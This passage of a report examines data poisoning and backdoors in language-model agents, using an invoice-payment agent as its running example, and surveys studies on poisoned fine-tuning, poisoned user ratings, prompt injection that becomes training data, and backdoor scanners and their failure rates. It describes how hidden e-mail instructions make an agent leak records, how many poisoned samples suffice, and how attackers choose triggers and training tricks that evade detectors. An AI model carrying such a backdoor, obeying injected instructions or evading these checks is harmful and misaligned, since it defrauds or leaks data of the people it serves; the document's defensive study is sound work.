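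In the second threat model, a developer fine-tunes a base model on clean data, but the base model already has a backdoor. In the third, the developer runs a "teacher" agent to collect traces, and the attacker, who never touches the dataset directly, controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses. Hidden instructions in that page or tool make the teacher carry out the malicious action, and its trace becomes training data for a smaller "student" model.

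| Where the attacker acts | Agent | Poisoned data | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Shop | 100 samples (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Fine-tuning data | Web | 454 samples (1%) | 99.1% |
| Base model | Airline | 50% before the clean fine-tuning | Above 90% |
| Base model | Web | 25% before the clean fine-tuning | 100% |
| Environment where the teacher collects traces | Shop | 200 samples (5%) | 100% |
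| Environment where the teacher collects traces | Web | 1,242 samples (2.3%) | 91.7% |

Below these amounts, the attack's success rate dropped sharply. For the shop agent, 40 poisoned samples had no effect and 80 gave a rate of only 1%, but 100 gave 97%. For the web agent, 225 samples (0.5%) was the smallest number with any effect. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

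A trigger that read like ordinary text worked much better than a random one. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a plausible 100-token trigger succeeded 98.2% of the time, while a string of random configuration codes succeeded only 8.4% of the time. Searching the data for gibberish is therefore likely to miss the more effective triggers.

The poisoned agents did their normal work about as well as agents trained on clean data, and clearly better than the untrained model. In the environment attack, training raised the shop agent's task success from 22.6% to 43.8%, so a builder who checked only that figure would have judged the training a success. The attack was easier to notice when the malicious action interfered with the task. When the researchers trained the web agent to go to the attacker's site rather than leak data, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks.

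The researchers then tried to screen the training data with four guardrail models, language models that other developers trained to flag unsafe content. Each cell below gives the percentage of poisoned samples flagged, followed by the percentage of clean samples flagged.

| Guardrail model | Web, poisoned data | Shop, poisoned data | Web, poisoned environment | Shop, poisoned environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
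| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.9 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

The only useful result in the table is AprielGuard's, which caught 69.3% of the poisoned samples with no false alarms. The poisoned web traces in that case still contained the attacker's hidden instructions, which the guardrail could detect. It would still have left nearly 400 of the 1,242 poisoned samples in the dataset. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean shop data because shop conversations are full of addresses and card numbers.

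Guardrails applied to the finished agent did little better. LlamaFirewall reduced the web attack's success rate from 91.7% to 84.6% and did not protect the shop agent. For the backdoored base models, the researchers tried Watch the Weights, which identifies the directions in which fine-tuning moved the weights and flags unusual activity along them. It detected every attack but also flagged 97% of the harmless airline tasks and all of the harmless web tasks. The researchers attribute these false alarms to clean calibration samples that did not resemble the agent's real work closely enough.

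Later work complicates the finding that backdoors in a base model survive clean fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues gave coding agents a backdoor that uploaded a file of credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code. Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean traces cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then barely changed these rates. *Malice in Agentland* also reports that reinforcement learning had little effect, probably because the reward depended only on finishing the task, which a poisoned agent still does. The two teams used different models, tasks and training settings, so it is hard to say how much protection clean fine-tuning usually gives. An attacker can also strengthen the backdoor before releasing the model. When Zhan and colleagues strengthened it in the 7-billion-parameter model, its success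 rate after clean fine-tuning was 74% rather than 20%.

Newer models may be harder to poison through examples alone. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) tested reasoning models that write code and found that poisoned fine-tuning could not reach a high success rate without making the model worse at ordinary coding. The researchers needed a round of reinforcement learning afterwards to repair the damage. The attack also almost disappeared unless the reasoning in the poisoned examples acknowledged the trigger. With both that reasoning and the reinforcement learning, the attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. It requires control of the whole training process, which someone who publishes a fine-tuned model for download would have, but a supplier who can only send invoices would not.

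### Poisoning through user feedback

Builders who train on user ratings give some influence over the model to everyone who can rate its answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by an ordinary user who can write prompts and rate the answers but cannot write the answers. To get the model to produce a false statement, the user asks it to toss a coin, then give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails. The user upvotes the false statement whenever it appears. If the builder later trains on these ratings, the model learns to prefer the false statement.

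The team simulated this feedback and trained open models with 7 billion parameters on it. With 200 poisoned ratings in a set of 2,000, the main model chose a false claim about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. The effect on open-ended answers was much weaker. At the usual doses, these answers reverted to what the model had learned before, and even 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000 produced the false claim in only 16% of them. With a second training method, direct preference optimisation, the false claim appeared in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones, although Hillel and colleagues call the method's effects comparable.

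The exception was code, where the model switched off a standard check of a server's identity in 60% of open-ended coding tasks after the same number of poisoned ratings (200). The researchers suggest that it is easier to strengthen a behavior the model already has than to teach it a new fact. If that is right, the builder of the payment agent should worry more about users rewarding shortcuts, such as skipping a confirmation step, than about users inventing a supplier.

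*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also finds that poisoned preferences carry over only partly. With 10% of the preference pairs poisoned, models learned to favour the attacker's answer on nearly all of those pairs but produced such answers much less often on new prompts. Neither experiment used an agent with tools, so it remains unclear how well poisoned ratings could train an agent to make a harmful tool call.

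### From a live session to the weights

An attack on a running agent can become training-time poisoning if the builder retrains on logs. For the payment agent, it could happen like this:

1. A supplier's e-mail contains hidden text telling the agent to forward a copy of the payment record to an outside address "for compliance".
2. The agent pays the invoice correctly and also forwards the record.
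3. The harness logs the session. The supplier got its money and nobody complained, so the log counts the session as a success.
4. At the end of the month, the company selects successful sessions for fine-tuning, including this one.
5. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the logged actions in similar circumstances, and forwarding the record is one of them.
6. The company deploys the new model. A similar e-mail now produces the same leak more reliably than before.

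The first two steps are ordinary indirect prompt injection. After step 5 the behaviour is in the weights, so deleting the e-mail and the log no longer removes it.

The environment attack in *Malice in Agentland* tests most of this path. Training on the teacher's traces raised the rate at which the student obeyed the hidden instructions from 17% to 100% for the shop agent and from 41% to 92% for the web agent. The traces had also passed the developer's checks. The web pipeline used one model to label each trace with a goal and another to reject traces that did not make sense, and enough poisoned traces passed both for the attack to work. But the test used the same hidden instructions during and after training, so it shows only that training can make an agent far more obedient to a known injection. It does not show that a short trigger would work later without those instructions.

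Syros and colleagues' result suggests another obstacle, because their attack depended on what the agent's reasoning contained, and a supplier writes the e-mail but not the reasoning. An agent that obeys an injection may well write down its reasons for doing so, but neither study tested whether that is enough for the attack to work on a modern reasoning model.

Some builders turn logs into written procedures, or "skills", that the agent loads later, without retraining. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack on this process. The attacker influences sessions, and a trusted program then distils them into a skill with a hidden condition. The path is almost the same as when a builder retrains on poisoned logs, but here the builder can remove the result by deleting the skill.

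### A hundred traces in twenty thousand

Suppose the company in version B collects 20,000 traces a month for fine-tuning, and one outsider can influence 100 of them, or 0.5%. The danger depends on whether the number of traces the outsider influences matters more than their share of the training data.

The shop experiment in *Malice in Agentland* cannot show whether success depends on the number of poisoned samples or their share of the dataset. The researchers added different amounts of poison to a clean dataset of fixed size, so the number and the share rose together. In that experiment, 100 poisoned samples were enough for 97% success, but 0.5% of the dataset would have been only 20 samples, and even 40 had no effect.

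Other studies varied them separately. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned fine-tuning examples needed stayed about the same as the dataset grew. Hillel and colleagues found much the same for feedback about fake financial news. With 100 poisoned ratings and 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the fake news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% with no poisoned ratings. They suggest that every poisoned example pushes the weights in the same direction, while most clean examples are unrelated to the planted behaviour and so do not counteract this.

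There is also evidence that the effect of poisoning depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. This was true of the diffuse preferences that Draganov and colleagues planted. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the effects in PoisonBench, a test of poisoned preference data, were log-linear in the percentage of poison.

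Hillel and colleagues' explanation suggests a way to reconcile these results. The attack's success may depend on the poisoned share of the examples that contain the trigger. If a phrase appears only in the attacker's 100 invoices, every example with the phrase teaches the malicious action, and the other 19,900 do little to correct it. If the phrase also appears in 900 ordinary invoices that the agent handled properly, only 10% of the examples with the phrase are poisoned. An attacker would therefore choose a phrase that other suppliers rarely use.

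The company's own selection of traces can also raise the outsider's share of the training data. If the company keeps only the 8,000 traces that staff marked as successful, and all 100 of the outsider's traces are among them, the share rises to 1.25%. If it trains on all the logs from the past six months, the share stays at 0.5% but the number of the outsider's traces rises to 600.

However, an attacker's e-mail poisons a trace only if the agent carries out the malicious action. If the agent obeys hidden instructions 17% of the time, as the untrained shop agent did, 100 e-mails yield 17 poisoned traces. That is fewer than the 40 that had no effect, but six months of logs would contain about 100.

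No number of poisoned traces is reliably safe. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) tested pairs of poisoned traces on a shopping agent. Most pairs failed completely, but a few succeeded, depending on which traces the researchers combined. A count of suspicious traces is a useful warning, but a builder should not stop looking because the count is below 40 or any other figure.

### What the builder can do about its data

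Most of the builder's controls depend on a provenance record for each training example. For the payment agent, the record should identify the session, the sender of every outside document, the model version that chose the actions, and whoever judged the session a success. If a supplier turns out to be fraudulent, the company can then find everything that supplier contributed. However, a poisoned invoice can have a complete and accurate record, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cautions that provenance mechanisms improve transparency but do not establish that a system behaves safely.

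These records also let the company pick out sessions that contain outside content. Excluding them all would be safest, but almost every useful session of the payment agent includes a supplier's e-mail. It is more practical to hold these sessions back from training until someone has confirmed the payment with the supplier. A month's delay would expose many misdirected payments, because unpaid suppliers complain. It would not expose the leak in the example above, because the supplier was paid.

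Limiting how much each contributor can supply works here much as it does for a provider's contractors. If the company accepted no more than 20 traces a month from any supplier, the outsider would need five supplier identities to contribute 100. Neither *Malice in Agentland* nor Hillel and colleagues tested such limits, so only this arithmetic supports the benefit. For feedback, *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching how fast ratings arrive, whether they arrive at suspiciously regular intervals, and whether one region suddenly produces far more five-star ratings than usual.

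*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops certified mathematical guarantees against attackers who adapt as new data arrives, and applies them to learning from human ratings. That test used a linear model on top of a fixed text encoder, so the guarantees do not carry over to an agent with billions of adjustable weights.

Reviewing examples in which the agent takes a consequential action is probably the best use of limited staff time. The guardrail models in *Malice in Agentland* looked for content that seemed unsafe, but sending data to a web address often seems fine out of context. The company can use its own records to compare every payment in the training data with the approved accounts and every outgoing message with a list of permitted recipients, then drop or investigate the mismatches. This check would have caught the data leaks in that study if the attacker's server was not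 on the list, although the researchers did not test it. It would miss a fraudulent account that an employee had already approved by mistake.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that filtering examples by quality can remove most poisoned data. As with a provider's filters, the attack can still succeed if enough poisoned examples remain. In the attack on the shop agent, 100 poisoned examples were enough, so removing half of 200 would not have prevented it.

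After training, the company can compare the new model with the old one. General benchmarks are little help, for the reasons above. But a builder has a big advantage over someone looking for a backdoor in an unfamiliar model, because a trigger planted by fine-tuning will usually appear somewhere in the builder's own data. The company can put unusual phrases from the training invoices into new test invoices and look for tool calls that only the new model makes. This would not catch traits that leave no visible sign in the text, such as those in the experiments on subliminal learning.

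Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) made the closest measurement in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. They gave an auditing language model the fine-tuning dataset, access to the models before and after training, and tools for testing them. The auditor detected 56.2% of malicious fine-tuning jobs with a false alarm rate of 1%. It detected 23.1% with the dataset alone, and 1.4% when it could only question the two models. Seeing the data first matters because the auditor can use it to decide what to ask.

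If a comparison turns up something bad, the company needs earlier versions of both the dataset and the model to go back to. Zhan and colleagues found that training on more clean data weakened their backdoors without removing them, which is a good argument for rolling back to an earlier model instead. Restoring a model from before the first poisoned example removes whatever the model learned from that example. When the company retrains, it has to leave out the poisoned examples and any logs that the poisoned model produced. In version B, all this is possible only if the provider still offers the earlier model.

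### Whether the provider shares the duty to screen

In version B, the company chose the data, but only the provider sees the training loss and the model's activations. The provider can also notice when the same suspicious examples appear in several customers' datasets, and it can spread the cost of a good auditing tool over thousands of training jobs. These are strong reasons to expect the provider to do some screening.

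Egler and colleagues designed their auditor for providers to use against customers who try to make a model answer dangerous requests, whereas in version B the customer is the victim. An auditor that tests for advice on weapons or malware could easily pass a model that pays the wrong supplier, since a payment request looks harmless to anyone who does not know which account is genuine. Egler and colleagues also assume that the base model is harmless, so their method does not check the provider's own training.

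The error rates also limit what a provider could promise. If one fine-tuning job in 1,000 were malicious, an auditor with these rates would flag about ten harmless jobs in every 1,000 and have a 56% chance of catching the malicious one, so about 95% of its warnings would be wrong. The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. A provider could not reasonably block every job its auditor flagged, but it could pass the warning to the customer, who can look up the supplier and account involved.

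The customer is responsible for the examples it chose and should check whether the actions in them were correct. The provider should screen the examples for known attack patterns, compare the model before and after training, and give the customer the results, including the training loss. A customer may reasonably not want the provider to read confidential documents such as supplier contracts, but it has already uploaded them for training. Its agreement with the provider can specify who may read the data and what the provider must report.

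## What a builder can check in a model it did not train

The company in version B can check its training examples against its own payment records, but it has no such records for the base model. The company in version A has no training examples to check. Both companies must judge the base model from what the provider passes on and from their own tests.

### Hashes and signatures

To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash of each file and signs the hashes with a private key. Whoever downloads the model computes the hashes again and checks them against the signature. *Sentry* (2025) explains that this lets a user confirm that nobody tampered with the files in transit. A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the key holder released, but not whether the model was trained on poisoned data.

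Sigstore, a signing service, ties each signature to an online identity and records it in a public log. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log shows who signed a file but not which registry distributed it. For a volunteer's adapter, the company may learn only an account name, but it can tell whether a later update came from the same account.

A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice in which publishers sign the weights but leave templates and metadata open to later changes. An attacker could then edit the chat template without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and checking all of it before use prevents this.

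*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every transformation of a model requires new hashes and a new signature. When a volunteer quantises the base model in version C to make it smaller, the developer's signature no longer matches the file. The volunteer can sign the smaller file, but that signature doesn't prove that the file came from the developer's original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". The company can avoid it by downloading the signed original and quantising it in-house.

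The Open Source Security Foundation has a specification for signing the files in a model directory, and NVIDIA uses it to sign the models in its catalogue. Someone also has to check the signatures, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing this check when a server downloads a model is still a manual step.

### Provenance records and bills of materials

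An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, such as the base model, adapters, datasets and software. It helps most after someone discovers a problem. For example, if researchers find poisoned data in a public dataset, a company with a complete list can see at once whether its model used that dataset. The list can't show that any dataset on it is clean.

The record is more useful when it is more detailed. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends a manifest that gives each data source's exact version, origin, content hashes, token counts and preprocessing. It should also cover fine-tuning and validation data. With version numbers and hashes, a customer could tell whether a crawl was made before or after a malicious Wikipedia edit. They could not tell this from a statement that the provider used "publicly available web data".

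The provider writes the manifest, so signing it proves only that the provider made the statements in it. There is also no settled list of what providers should hand over, as NIST's request for information shows.

### System cards, audits, warranties and notices

A system card is evidence that the provider ran certain tests on a certain version of the model and chose to report the results. Its value as evidence about backdoors depends on how often the testers find a backdoor when one is present.

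An outside audit adds independence, but an auditor can examine only what the provider makes available. An auditor with only a chat interface has no better access than an ordinary customer, so the audit report should state whether the auditors saw the weights and training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, recommends that organisations have a dedicated red team or certification body test models before critical use. It also calls traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for large language models. So a certificate could show that a provider followed good procedures, but it could not rule out a backdoor.

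A contractual warranty may give the company a claim if the promise turns out to be false, but it proves nothing about the weights. If the provider promises only that it screened its data and knows of no backdoor, that promise could be true even if the model has one, and the company might have no claim. A promise that the model contains no backdoor would protect the company better, but a careful provider has good reason to refuse it, because it can't know. The company would also have to prove that the fault lay in the weights, and its logs might be equally consistent with a prompt injection. A duty on the provider to preserve the model version and help investigate may therefore be more useful than a broad warranty.

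The company needs notice of model changes so that it knows when its old test results no longer apply. Some providers offer dated versions of a model alongside a name that always refers to the newest one. The payment agent should use a dated version, and the contract should require the provider to give notice before altering or retiring it. A customer of a hosted model can't hash the weights to check that they are unchanged, so it has to trust the provider to keep the same model under the same version name. Repeating a fixed set of prompts may reveal that something has changed, but not what or why.

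### What a clean test run proves

With a hosted model, the company can test only behaviour. Suppose it runs *n* independently drawn invoices through the agent and sees no fraudulent payment. If *p* is the chance of failure on one such invoice, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.
$$

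For 10,000 tests, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. A company that pays 10,000 invoices a month could therefore average up to about three fraudulent payments a month, consistent with its test results. The bound holds only for invoices drawn from the same distribution as the tests.

The trigger in the earlier example occurs in one invoice per million. The chance that 10,000 tests include it at all is

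$$
1 - (1 - 0.000001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00995,
$$

or about 1%. A million tests would raise the chance to 63%, and the company would need about three million to reach 95%. If the agent obeyed the trigger only 8% of the time, a rate compatible with Hu and colleagues' results, it would need about 37 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing one failure.

The two calculations are consistent. A failure rate of one in a million is far below 3 in 10,000, so the conclusion that ordinary invoices are safe is correct. But the tests do not measure the risk from an invoice that an attacker has written to contain the trigger.

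The company can improve its odds by testing likely triggers systematically. It can run the agent with the clock set to each day of the next three years, or with the name of each supplier and software package it uses. This works for short lists, but if the trigger is a combination of trade terms, there may be too many to test. A list of 200 terms gives 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples, even if the company varies nothing else in the invoice.

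General benchmarks do little to help a builder detect a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) trained about 800 backdoored models and found that their average scores stayed within roughly 2.5% of those of clean models. TruthfulQA scores, which measure whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10%, and the paper suggests that defenders monitor them. But the paper compared each backdoored model with a clean one fine-tuned on otherwise similar data, and an outside builder rarely has such a clean model.

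### Why chat tests do not carry over to the harness

The coverage calculation assumes that each test has some chance of containing the trigger. Tests in a chat window will never contain a trigger such as the name of a payment tool, however many prompts the company tries.

The company should therefore test the payment agent in its production harness, with the real standing instructions, memory and permissions. It needs to replace only the connection to the bank, using a stand-in with the same name and description as the real tool, because a tool called "test bank" might keep the trigger from occurring. Some test conversations should run over many turns, since a trigger can depend on context built up in earlier turns. When the company adds a tool or changes the agent's instructions, it has to repeat the tests that the change could affect.

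### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

A company that holds the weights can look inside the model as well as question it. In February 2026, Microsoft published a method for scanning language models for backdoors without knowing the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, started from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner works in four steps:

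1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It picks out strings that recur in this text.
3. It places each candidate string before ordinary questions, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
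4. It flags the model if one of those ten changes the answers enough.

In the third step, the score for a candidate *x* is an average over a set of prompts *P*:

$$
L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr].
$$

A lower score is more suspicious. The attention term is low when the model gives little attention to the candidate string as it processes the prompt. The entropy term is low when the output becomes unusually predictable, and the divergence term is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The Greek letters are the weights on each term.

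The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed hostile reply and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at the same 95% level. It also found more backdoors than two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, in every model family where those methods finished.

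The scanner's first three steps don't require knowledge of the attacker's aim. The last step is less general, because the researchers used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. To catch a backdoor that redirects payments, the company would probably need a measure that detects a changed account number, and would need to run the test prompts with the payment tool attached.

Other researchers found clear limits. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) ran the released scanner on four models with explicit triggers and detected the backdoor in two. The scanner detected none of the backdoors in 18 models where a whole type of task, such as writing verse, activated the poisoned behaviour, since these models had no trigger string for it to reconstruct. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea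 on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the company's scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and can't scan models available only through an API. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

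### Other ways to look for a backdoor

Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender knows which bad behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. They tested about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. The real trigger came first in half of the 28 combinations of model and attack. This shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger that is among the candidates, but a real builder would have to find it first. Methods that searched for the trigger by optimising the input never found it. They found generic strings that made the model misbehave instead.

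A hit in such a search does not prove tampering either. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random candidates changed the result. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model picks up by accident and that an attacker can exploit much like a planted backdoor. The company cannot accept a model that pays the wrong account for either reason, but only a planted backdoor is evidence against the supplier.

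When the original model is public, the company can compare it with the fine-tuned version. This suits version C well, because the adapter is the change in the weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) translates the main directions of such changes into ranked lists of words. Its best method put a word describing the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, all built on one 4-billion-parameter model. The paper presents this result as a way to compare methods, not as a detector, because a real auditor does not know which word to look for.

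They also trained clean control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One method ranked the trigger just as high in a control, so its high ranking shows that a model has learned to notice the phrase, not that the phrase activates anything harmful. No method withstood both of the ways an attacker can hide. Reordering the model's internal units can defeat weight comparisons, and training the model to behave like the original on ordinary inputs can defeat comparisons of outputs or activations.

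*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a method that reads a model's weights without running the model. The method recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, but it recovered none in the 16 backdoors made by an attacker who knew which layers it examined.

Sun and colleagues' own method needs only the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models, so the company in version B could use it if the provider reveals the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. From a list of 141 tasks, the method picks the three on which the two models' next-token probabilities differ most. For those three, it then looks for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and in none of the original's. The method depends on having the right task on its list. When the researchers removed that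 task, it classified 100 of 108 poisoned models as clean. It would also miss a payment backdoor that fires on one invoice in a thousand, because the thief's account number would appear in far fewer than 60% of the answers.

| Study | What the tester needs | Poisoned models | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model files | 47, up to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 with fixed replies; 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
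| Hughes and colleagues | The weights, the feared behaviour and a list containing the trigger | 28 combinations of model and attack, up to 70 billion parameters | Trigger ranked first in 14 | Varied widely; many harmless strings also scored high |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | The weights of both models | 12 settings at 4 billion parameters | Telling word in the top ten in 11 | No yes-or-no verdict |
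| Sun and colleagues | The outputs and some token probabilities of both models | 108 Llama models with 8 billion parameters | Correct task for 56, including 45 of the 53 attacks that worked well | 1 of 30 clean models |

These rates apply to the backdoors each team chose to plant. Suppose the company puts the chance of a backdoor at 2% and Microsoft's scanner finds nothing. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors, the earlier formula for a clean audit lowers the chance to about 0.25%. If half of the plausible backdoors are triggered by meaning or context and the scanner catches none of those, the chance falls only to 1.1%. The 2% and the one-half are invented figures, but the second calculation is closer to the payment agent's situation, because a sensible attacker would choose a trigger that public scanners miss.

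A builder who knows what malicious action a backdoor causes may still be unable to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known malicious action to a trigger based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite theoretical results showing that an attacker can in principle make a backdoor undetectable.

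### Why fine-tuning is not a repair

A builder's own fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor that the builder can't find. Some clean training weakens backdoors, but *Sleeper Agents* and later experiments show that a backdoor can survive it. According to *From Poisoned to Aware*, existing safety training fails largely because the hidden trigger is hard to uncover.

The builder also can't measure whether the repair worked. If the poisoned agent passed 10,000 tests before fine-tuning, passing them again afterwards doesn't show that the fine-tuning helped. Adversarial training against suspected triggers can also make backdoors harder to detect, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note happened in *Sleeper Agents*.

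Deleting parts of the model is no more dependable. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, the success rate of a backdoor that disabled refusals fell from about 21% to 10%. The models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. When the researchers removed 90% of the weights, general ability fell to the level of guessing, but a backdoor that made answers hostile became more effective, rising from 46% to between 61% and 81%. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem. A builder that suspects its base model is poisoned should replace it with one from a different source or with a version from before the suspected poisoning.

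### Hosted and open-weight models compared

The provider of a hosted model has ways to detect and fix a backdoor that its customers lack. It sees requests from many companies, so it may notice an attack on one before the same trigger reaches another. If it still has the training data, it can look there for the cause. Once it has a clean version of the model, it can quickly switch every customer to that version. But customers have to trust that the provider is watching for the right thing, and if someone inside the provider planted the backdoor, the same organisation controls the monitoring.

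With open weights, the company can keep the exact version it tested for as long as it likes and use a hash to confirm that nothing has changed. It can also run scanners, compare the model with its original, and run it on a machine cut off from the network. Matsuoka points out that a model on an isolated machine cannot send data out by itself, whereas the operator of a hosted model can keep customers' prompts without a backdoor.

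A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model is also responsible for repairing it. If researchers discover a backdoor in the base model, there may be no one who is obliged to tell the company, and the poisoned copy keeps running until someone replaces it. A company that pays another firm to host the model avoids some of this work but has weaker evidence about what it is using, because it can scan the public file but has to trust that the firm runs the same one.

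Which arrangement gives more assurance depends on who will do the checking. A company with no machine-learning staff gains little from the right to inspect weights. It is probably better off with version A if the provider offers dated versions, gives notice of changes and publishes how many planted backdoors its auditors found. A company with staff who can test models could reasonably prefer a signed open-weight model with an adapter it trained itself. Version C as it stands is the weakest choice, because the company takes on work the provider would otherwise do but can't examine how the adapter was trained.

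## Runtime controls that limit what a poisoned model can do

A builder cannot rule out a backdoor by testing, so the company in version A has to work out what the payment agent could do if its hosted model had one. That depends on the harness and the systems behind it, most of which the company controls.

### What a leak requires

Matsuoka breaks the theft of a secret by an agent into five conditions, all of which must hold:

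$$
S \land T \land A \land E \land R.
$$

*S* means the agent can read a secret, such as suppliers' bank details. *T* means the trigger is active, and *A* means the agent has the authority to act. *E* means there is a route out of the company, and *R* means an attacker can receive and decode what comes out. If any of the five is false, the whole expression is false and the attacker gets nothing.

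An experiment called Back-Reveal (2026) met all five. As Matsuoka describes it, the researchers fine-tuned three open models to recognise ordinary terms from fields such as medicine. When these terms appeared, the agent searched its session memory, encoded what it found and sent it in a web request to the attacker's server. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time. But the attack needed an agent that could both read stored memory and contact an unapproved server, and a builder can avoid giving an agent both abilities.

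Blocking the exit is harder than the formula suggests, because *E* is true if any exit is open. With *n* possible exits,

$$
E = E_1 \lor E_2 \lor \dots \lor E_n,
\qquad
\neg E = \neg E_1 \land \neg E_2 \land \dots \land \neg E_n.
$$

The company therefore has to close every channel through which data can leave, including e-mail, web requests, search queries, domain name lookups and images that load automatically from a remote address. In version A, the company cannot close the channel to the model provider, so its only defense against an attacker who works there is to keep secrets out of the prompts.

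### What a harmful action requires

Matsuoka also analyses a larger attack, in which a backdoor makes many agents delete data at once. For a backdoor placed before the model's release, the conditions are

$$
Q_{\text{pre}} = I \land D \land T \land A \land W \land U \land R_I \land R_T.
$$

The malicious rule must be present (*I*), stay dormant but intact until the attacker needs it (*D*), and encounter its trigger (*T*). The agent must have authority to act (*A*) on a target within its reach (*W*), and recovery must fail (*U*). The poisoned release (*R<sub>I</sub>*) and the trigger (*R<sub>T</sub>*) must also reach enough agents to cause damage on the scale in question.

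The attack works only if all eight conditions hold, so removing any one of them blocks it. A set of conditions whose removal blocks the attack is called a "cut set", so each condition is a cut set by itself.

The result changes a little when Matsuoka adds two more routes for the attacker: planting the rule in agents' memory after release, and spreading it from one agent to another. All three routes share the first six conditions, so removing any one of those conditions still blocks the whole attack. Stopping only the poisoned release fails, because the attacker can plant the rule in memory instead. A defender who relies on limiting the attack's reach has to block the spread between agents and also block either the delivery of triggers or both ways of planting the rule.

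The formula also applies to a single fraudulent payment, although the two terms about reaching many agents matter little in that case. The table applies the other six terms to version A.

| Condition | In the payment agent | Who can remove it | How dependable the removal is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence (*I*) | The weights contain the rule | Mainly the provider, by screening data and testing the model | Uncertain, because no test proves that a backdoor is absent |
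| Dormancy (*D*) | The rule survives until the attacker uses it | Mainly the provider, by retraining or replacing the model | Uncertain, because backdoors can survive further training |
| Trigger (*T*) | An invoice, date or tool name activates the rule | The company, in part, by restricting who can send the agent content | Uncertain, because a date needs no sender |
| Authority (*A*) | The harness carries out the model's payment request | The company | Strong, if every request passes an outside check |
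| Reachable target (*W*) | The bank tool can pay the thief's account | The company and its bank | Strong, if the list of payable accounts is correct |
| Failed recovery (*U*) | Nobody stops or reverses the payment in time | The company and its bank | Partial, because some payments are final |

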